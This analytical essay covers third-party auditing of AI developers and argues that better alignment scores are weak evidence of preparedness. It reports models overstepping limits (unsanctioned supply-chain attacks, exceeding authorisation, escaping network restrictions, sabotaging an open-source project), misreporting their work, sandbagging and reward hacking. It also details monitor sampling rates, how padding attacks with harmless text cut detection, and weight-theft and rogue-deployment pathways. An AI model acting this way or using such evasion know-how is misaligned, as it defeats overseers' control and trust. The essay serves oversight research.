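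Anthropic's outside reviewers have instead used private information to test arguments the company had already written. On October 20, METR published its review of the misalignment section of the company's August risk report, and on November 5 it published its review of the section on automated research. The continuous arrangement Amodei promised would also let reviewers look for problems that Anthropic hasn't thought to write about.

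### Proposals for stronger assessments

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, propose a fuller version of the embedded assessment. Evaluators would have the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments. At a minimum, they would examine how the developer monitors and restricts its internal agents and how well its models are aligned. The developer would grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluators.

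The assessment would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. The evaluator would state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepted and report its progress on them, which would address unverified repairs.

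An evaluator who spends years in the same offices may come to share the staff's assumptions or become reluctant to criticise people they know. Charnock and colleagues say little about this disadvantage of continuous access. A developer could reduce it by rotating individual evaluators while keeping the assessment continuous, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for grading assessments by how much confidence they justify. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about particular systems, while those at the higher levels take less on trust and examine the company as a whole.

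Level 1 is the best current practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The November pilots provide some of the private information expected at level 2, but they seem too narrow to support a judgement about OpenAI as a whole.

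The levels would help readers who see only the word "audited". They would also discourage a developer from presenting a narrow check as a general endorsement. But readers would still need answers to the five questions, because a single grade could hide an important gap. For example, an auditor might have excellent access to models but almost none to the people who decide whether to stop a training run.

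Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They call for a body to oversee auditors, like the one that supervises auditors of American public companies, and for new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Their paper lists contributors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain work from these proposals. This is a reason to examine the costs carefully, though these organisations also know the current obstacles better than most.

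*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the simpler proposal that every evaluation report should describe who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. An audit card includes more about the auditors and the conditions they worked under than STREAM, which mainly covers the test.

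Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to early 2025. They scored how fully each report covered each subject, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20, including those by METR, Apollo and the UK's AISI, scored 0 for selection and payment. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a report on a well-run evaluation could score low.

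Several evaluators now disclose much more about the terms they work under. METR's account of its own restraint and Transluce's advance list of restrictions both cover subjects that the older reports left out. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Audit cards would place little burden on developers, since an evaluator can state that it had no access to internal messages without revealing their contents.

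### What companies have to accept

According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the November assessments support its commitments under the accord. Zvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and worries that the company is retreating from it. The accord's promise of independent assessment is easier to keep, because an independent assessment can still cover very little.

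Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring an outside audit. Charnock and colleagues explain that large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with these requirements.

The law determines whether an audit takes place, but the developer still chooses and hires the auditor. A compliance auditor could also confirm that a developer followed its framework without judging whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A developer whose framework promised only a brief test before release could pass by running one. The audit would still be useful for catching broken promises, which outsiders often can't detect.

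In the EU, developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice agree to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test their models. This commitment covers model evaluations, which evaluators can often carry out without seeing how a company uses its models internally.

California legislators have considered a different approach. AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. A registry helps customers and officials find out who an auditor is and whether others have complained. It would do less to improve an audit in which a reputable auditor had too little time or access, so it would work best alongside rules about the terms of audits.

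### Trade secrets and dependence on access

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what evaluators see. The Straits Times reports that companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. An evaluator working in a developer's offices may overhear a conversation about an unreleased training method and remember it after returning every document. Detailed knowledge of a company's security could also help an attacker.

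Other industries manage similar risks without excluding inspectors. Charnock and colleagues cite European bank inspectors, who work in lockable offices with read-only access to relevant systems. They also cite American rules that make certain senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work with institutions they supervised. AI developers could supply the devices evaluators use, record what evaluators open, check what they take away, and agree on a similar waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Under strict enough rules, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can move directly to a rival.

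These measures protect secrets by controlling where information goes, so a developer can share more with evaluators. They don't justify letting the developer choose the evaluators' conclusions. A company could remove the details of a training method from a report and leave in the finding that the method encouraged deception. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo reflects this difference, since OpenAI agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But readers can't check how OpenAI applies this rule, so Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is an important part of the agreement.

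Legal exposure is harder to remove. A court can order evaluators to hand over their records, and Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court that made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The concern is practical for OpenAI, which California sued over its safety record the same week the company announced the pilots, according to ITPro. A developer that invites close scrutiny may create evidence against itself that it could have avoided by refusing. Legal protection for evaluations could reduce this disadvantage, but protection that is too broad could also hide evidence that victims of an accident would need.

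Evaluators face a different pressure, because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite them again instead of censoring it. Access is valuable to an organisation whose purpose is to study frontier models, even without payment. METR's admission that its working relationships affected its decisions is direct evidence of this pressure, and a less candid evaluator might feel it just as strongly without telling readers.

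Compulsory audits would prevent a developer from refusing all scrutiny, but it could still choose the most accommodating auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing. They also want many more qualified auditors, which could reduce the burden on the few existing ones. Without standard terms, however, more auditors would give a developer more chances to find a lenient one.

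## Whether better alignment scores show preparedness for catastrophe

Even if outside evaluators confirmed every alignment score a developer published, the scores would describe only its models, while preparedness also depends on the company. The argument from better scores to preparedness needs four premises, which developers rarely set out together:

1. Alignment scores measure the behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe.
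2. Models behave in real use much as they do in tests.
3. Failures become rarer faster than the number of actions models take and the harm per failure grow.
4. Safeguards, security and incident response cover the remaining risk.

If one of these premises is false, better scores are still good news about the model, but they are weak evidence about the company.

### Ordinary misconduct and catastrophic misconduct

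Alignment tests mostly count minor misconduct, such as overclaiming or ignoring an instruction, so the overall score can improve while a more dangerous tendency gets worse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many misconduct flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, when AISI tested Astra in simulated cyber exercises before its release, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

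AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and cautions that awareness of the simulation may have influenced the model. Astra's greater skill may also explain part of the rise in completed attacks. The 29.2% figure is therefore not a forecast of real attacks, but anyone who relied on the coding result would have expected an improvement.

Some routes to catastrophe would be hard to detect with an alignment test. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic considers a model that undermines safety research by doing it slightly badly, for example by writing buggy code or pursuing unpromising ideas, each of which could pass for an honest mistake. Anthropic argues that sandbagging on a scale that mattered would lower the quality of work its researchers watch closely. It thinks sandbagging is unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to implement an experiment correctly on a priority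 project. This is limited reassurance, because even a doubling would matter if safety research had to keep pace with rapidly improving models.

The best defence of the first premise is that minor misconduct seems to lead to serious misconduct. When Anthropic trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating, it went on to attack simulated companies. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks is therefore some evidence against worse behaviour. But the experiment shows only that cheating can lead to attacks, and a model could become dangerous in other ways.

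### From tests to real use

Models' ability to recognise tests is one reason to doubt the second premise, and the short time available for testing is another. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) point out that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. They argue that developers and governments should rely less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

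Anthropic can answer that its final assessment includes this internal use, so it doesn't rely only on tests. Nearly all the severe incidents it found were also in earlier versions, and it considers the final model greatly improved. This is a good answer for the kinds of work staff had already given the model. But Anthropic itself says much of the remaining risk comes from changes in how it uses the model, such as a new internal harness that brings out previously unseen behaviour.

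### More actions and worse failures

The system card for Mythos Preview describes the model as Anthropic's best aligned to date, but also says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk, because it is more capable, works with more autonomy and is better at getting around restrictions. Verma and Tkeshelashvili quote the card's analogy of a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because clients hire the better guide for harder climbs.

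Verma and Tkeshelashvili find the mountain-guide analogy misleading because a climber chooses the guide and the mountain. They compare the public to passengers on an aircraft whose engine is AI. Their objection is about who accepts the risk, and it does not affect Anthropic's main point that a lower failure rate can coexist with greater expected harm.

Expected harm is the number of actions multiplied by the failure rate and the average harm per failure. If a developer replaces a model with one that fails a tenth as often but takes 30 times as many actions and does three times as much harm when it fails, expected harm increases ninefold.

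| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 million | 30 million | 30 times |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | One tenth |
| Failures | 100 | 300 | 3 times |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 3 units | 3 times |
| Expected harm | 100 units | 900 units | 9 times |

The developer could truthfully report that it had cut failures per action by 90%, even though expected harm had risen from 100 units to 900. To keep expected harm at 100, it would have had to cut the failure rate by a factor of 90.

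A defender of the third premise could object that most of the extra actions may be harmless routine tasks. If the number of high-stakes actions had only tripled, expected harm would have fallen slightly, to 90 units. Outsiders therefore need to know how often models act where a failure could be serious, but developers are more likely to publish failure rates. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about working around obstacles, or tried to hide it, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single outputs). That could still mean almost 2,000 cases in a billion completions, and Anthropic doesn't give the total.

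The average harm per failure can also mislead, because a more capable model can cause kinds of damage that its predecessor could not. Anthropic concludes that it must improve its protections faster as capabilities grow, not just maintain them. But in a post of August 31, it wrote that by early April it had determined that its "exposure was growing faster than our defenses". It was referring to security, where a low rate of misconduct by the model is only part of what is needed.

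### The chance of an attempt and the chance of success

A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic's risk update uses its alignment assessment to estimate the chance of an attempt, and its assessment of monitoring and security to estimate the chance of success. If a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic and an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the risk is 0.1%. If its successor is half as likely to try but four times as likely to succeed, the risk doubles to 0.2%.

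Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview is too poor at concealment to have hidden any bad aims during testing or to evade monitoring reliably. Both claims depend on the same judgment, so if Anthropic has underestimated the model's ability to conceal, its estimates of both risks are too low.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is bad at concealment, in which case it has a 1% chance of attempting harm and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries. If it is good at concealment, good test results are less reassuring, and those chances rise to 10% and 80%. The average chance of an attempt is 1.9% and the average chance of success is 17%, which multiply to about 0.3%. Calculating the risk separately for each case and then combining them gives about 0.9%, almost three times as much, because a model that conceals well is more likely both to attempt harm and to succeed. According to thezvi's *Anthropic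 Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities.

In the April update, Anthropic applies its estimate to six pathways, including sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, the model stealing its own weights, and a rogue deployment. Of its 21 ratings of factors that reduce these risks, 11 are "moderate" and 10 are "weak". For a lasting rogue deployment, three of the four factors are rated weak. Several modest protections can together be strong if they fail for different reasons, but many of these protections depend on the model being bad at concealment.

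### Ratings from October 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic summarises its risk estimates in a few words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, for the models in use that summer. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes its rating. The summary in the Mythos 5 system card originally gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the detailed section.

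| Date | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low, after the correction |
| August 2026 | Models as of July 15, including the unreleased Model 2 | Low |
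| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The ratings are only roughly comparable because their scope changed. Anthropic called the threat "sabotage" in its February risk report and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August. NDTV's account of the Opus 4.6 rating mentions heavy use by governments as well as AI developers. The April update covers only use inside Anthropic, on the grounds that few customers had access to Mythos Preview. The August report lists eight pathways, which now include harm to research at other AI developers and to decisions within major governments.

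The ratings aren't tied to numbers, so the risk could have increased several times over between October and June and still been rated "very low". They also cover only the worst outcomes. In April, Anthropic gave priority to actions that could make later disasters much more likely, for example by raising the chance of a global catastrophe by half.

The August change doesn't necessarily mean the models had become worse, since Anthropic attributed it to uncertainty after the summer's incidents. thezvi agrees with "low" for the same reason, and also notes that Anthropic rated one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". The total could hardly have been "very low" in that case.

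Alignment scores mostly improved over the same period. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in the company's audit, though slightly worse than Opus 5, and the risk rating remained "low". Despite the changes in scope, the ratings show that a developer can become less confident about avoiding catastrophe while its models score better.

### Monitoring and response

The fourth premise depends on systems that alignment scores don't measure. If a developer's safeguards used to stop 80% of failures before they caused harm, they would now have to stop about 98% to offset the ninefold increase in the example above.

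The April update describes the monitoring of Anthropic's internal agents in unusual detail. One automated monitor read all of the model's reasoning and output from the most common agent software, but only 5% of other output that involved tools. A second monitor, which also read the prompts, checked a quarter of the exchanges in that software that contained actions and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. A later stage discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags, and researchers reviewed about 50 records a week. The monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Separate checks covered training, but the incidents that became known in the summer happened during evaluations.

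Anthropic also tested its monitoring. The second monitor caught 87% of the attacks in one difficult test set, but only 32% when long stretches of harmless text surrounded each attack. Anthropic considers the second figure less representative because in practice it runs the monitor repeatedly over a long record. Neither version of the monitor caught the best attack that METR's tester devised. When staff planted five records of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, the final stage surfaced four. With only five records, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%.

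To stop an attack, every stage of monitoring and response has to work. If monitors cover 90% of a model's actions, flag 90% of the attacks they see and pass 80% of those to a person, and staff respond correctly and in time to 80% of them, the company stops about 52% of attacks. Anthropic conceded in April that it had not evaluated how well it would identify a misaligned model or find a remedy when investigating an alert.

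Anthropic's best argument is that it doesn't have to catch every attempt. Much of the possible damage is reversible, and catching one attempt would lead staff to search for others. Anthropic thinks a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once. In its calculation, Anthropic assumes the model has the same independent chance of attacking at each of many opportunities. The probability of exactly one attack, rather than none or two or more, is then at most about 37%.

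However, in another 37% of cases the model never attacks. Among the cases where it does attack, it attacks only once in about 58%. If the expected number of attacks over the whole period is 0.1, that share rises to 95%. The argument holds for a model that attacks often, but a model that rarely attacks would usually give the monitors only one chance to catch it. For irreversible harm, such as stolen weights, finding out afterwards may be too late.

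Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents and added real-time checks to its evaluations. thezvi is sceptical of arguments that Anthropic would notice serious misconduct, because the company noticed its own summer incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted a search.

### Misuse and theft

Anthropic's misalignment ratings exclude deliberate misuse. An aligned model can still help an attacker who lies about the purpose of a request or splits it into innocent-looking parts, so developers need separate tests of their filters, account checks and refusals. Misuse results can also differ from alignment results. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify.

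A filter also protects only while it is running. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. The disclosure led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from known weapons. An alignment audit would not have found the gap, because it was in the protection around the model.

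A model's original alignment score is almost irrelevant once its weights are stolen, because the thief can run the model without filters or monitoring and retrain it to remove its refusals. Thieves also have more reason to steal a better model. In April, Anthropic limited access to its weights, restricted the rate at which data could leave sensitive systems, and required a second employee to approve access requests. It designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but not against nation states with highly advanced attacks or insiders with access to systems that process the weights.

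Alignment helps somewhat against outsiders, since a model that resists planted instructions is harder to hijack. Mythos 5.1 got the company's best score yet on one external test of this resistance. But evidence that the weights are secure has to come from tests of the company's computers, staff and procedures.

### Decisions under pressure

The best evidence that alignment scores contribute to preparedness is OpenAI's decision, announced on September 28, 2026, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and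 authorisation".

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI's decision shows that a bad alignment result can stop a launch even when the company has commercial reasons to go ahead. This is better evidence of preparedness than a good score would have been, because a good score would not have required OpenAI to give anything up.

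The decision also shows that a new model can be less aligned than the last one, so developers can't assume that failures will keep getting rarer. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't remove the danger inside the company. Rai reports that OpenAI has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users and plans to keep refining this one. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its network restrictions.

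Training changes have reduced some known failures. Anthropic also made a substantial security effort in the spring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and didn't let teams return to their usual work until they met strict criteria.

The summer's incidents came to light after this effort and after favourable assessments. In June, Anthropic had rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5 as very low. In late July, the model tried to sabotage a real open-source project during AISI's test. Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

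The incidents don't strictly refute the "very low" rating, because none of Anthropic's pathways describes an attack on an unrelated project during a test. thezvi argues that the threat model focuses too much on intentional harm, while most of the harm in OpenAI's incident was incidental. Anthropic's April definition does include side effects of misaligned actions, though not honest mistakes. Either way, people who read the rating could easily not have expected what happened that summer.

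Anthropic also weakened one of its commitments in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, announced on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped the earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

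A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic also aims to have outsiders review the risk reports the new policy requires, and it has continued to pause particular activities, including external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training.

These pauses are evidence of caution, but they were at Anthropic's discretion and lasted weeks. A pledge matters most when safeguards are inadequate and a competitor is close behind, because that is when a company has the strongest incentive to continue. Under the new policy, Anthropic makes fewer promises for that situation, however well the model scores on alignment.

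### Direct evidence of preparedness

Developers could test their preparedness directly, and some already publish part of the evidence. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI has new monitoring software designed to flag anomalous agents within 15 minutes. The 15-minute limit is a target, like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, and outsiders would need to know how often the company meets it.

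| Evidence | How a developer could produce it | Public evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested response plan | Stage incidents without warning staff, and publish the time taken to detect, stop and report them | OpenAI's time targets; Anthropic's admission in April that it had not evaluated its investigations |
| Monitoring coverage | Publish the share of agent actions monitored in each kind of use, and the share of planted attacks that reach a person | Anthropic's sampling rates, and a trial with five planted records |
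| Working filters | Send forbidden test requests every day and record any that get through | Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap |
| Verified security | Have outsiders try to steal dummy weights and break out of sandboxes | Anthropic's description of its controls and the attackers they exclude |
| Ability to stop | Name who can halt a run or release and under what conditions, and record each use of this power | OpenAI's shelved release, and pauses at both companies |
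| Exposure | Count high-stakes actions and list the permissions agents have | Mostly general descriptions of use |

A few exercises would not prove that a company is prepared for a catastrophe. A company that detected all 20 incidents in a series of surprise tests could still be missing about one in seven similar incidents. But the exercises would reveal faults that no alignment score could, such as an on-call engineer who dismisses the alert or a victim whom nobody knows how to contact.

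thezvi objects that a list of eight dangers, each with an explanation of how Anthropic has dealt with it, is weak evidence that the company could handle a ninth. The list would be more convincing if Anthropic had not known the eight in advance. Outsiders should therefore design some of the exercises and keep them secret from the staff who will have to respond.
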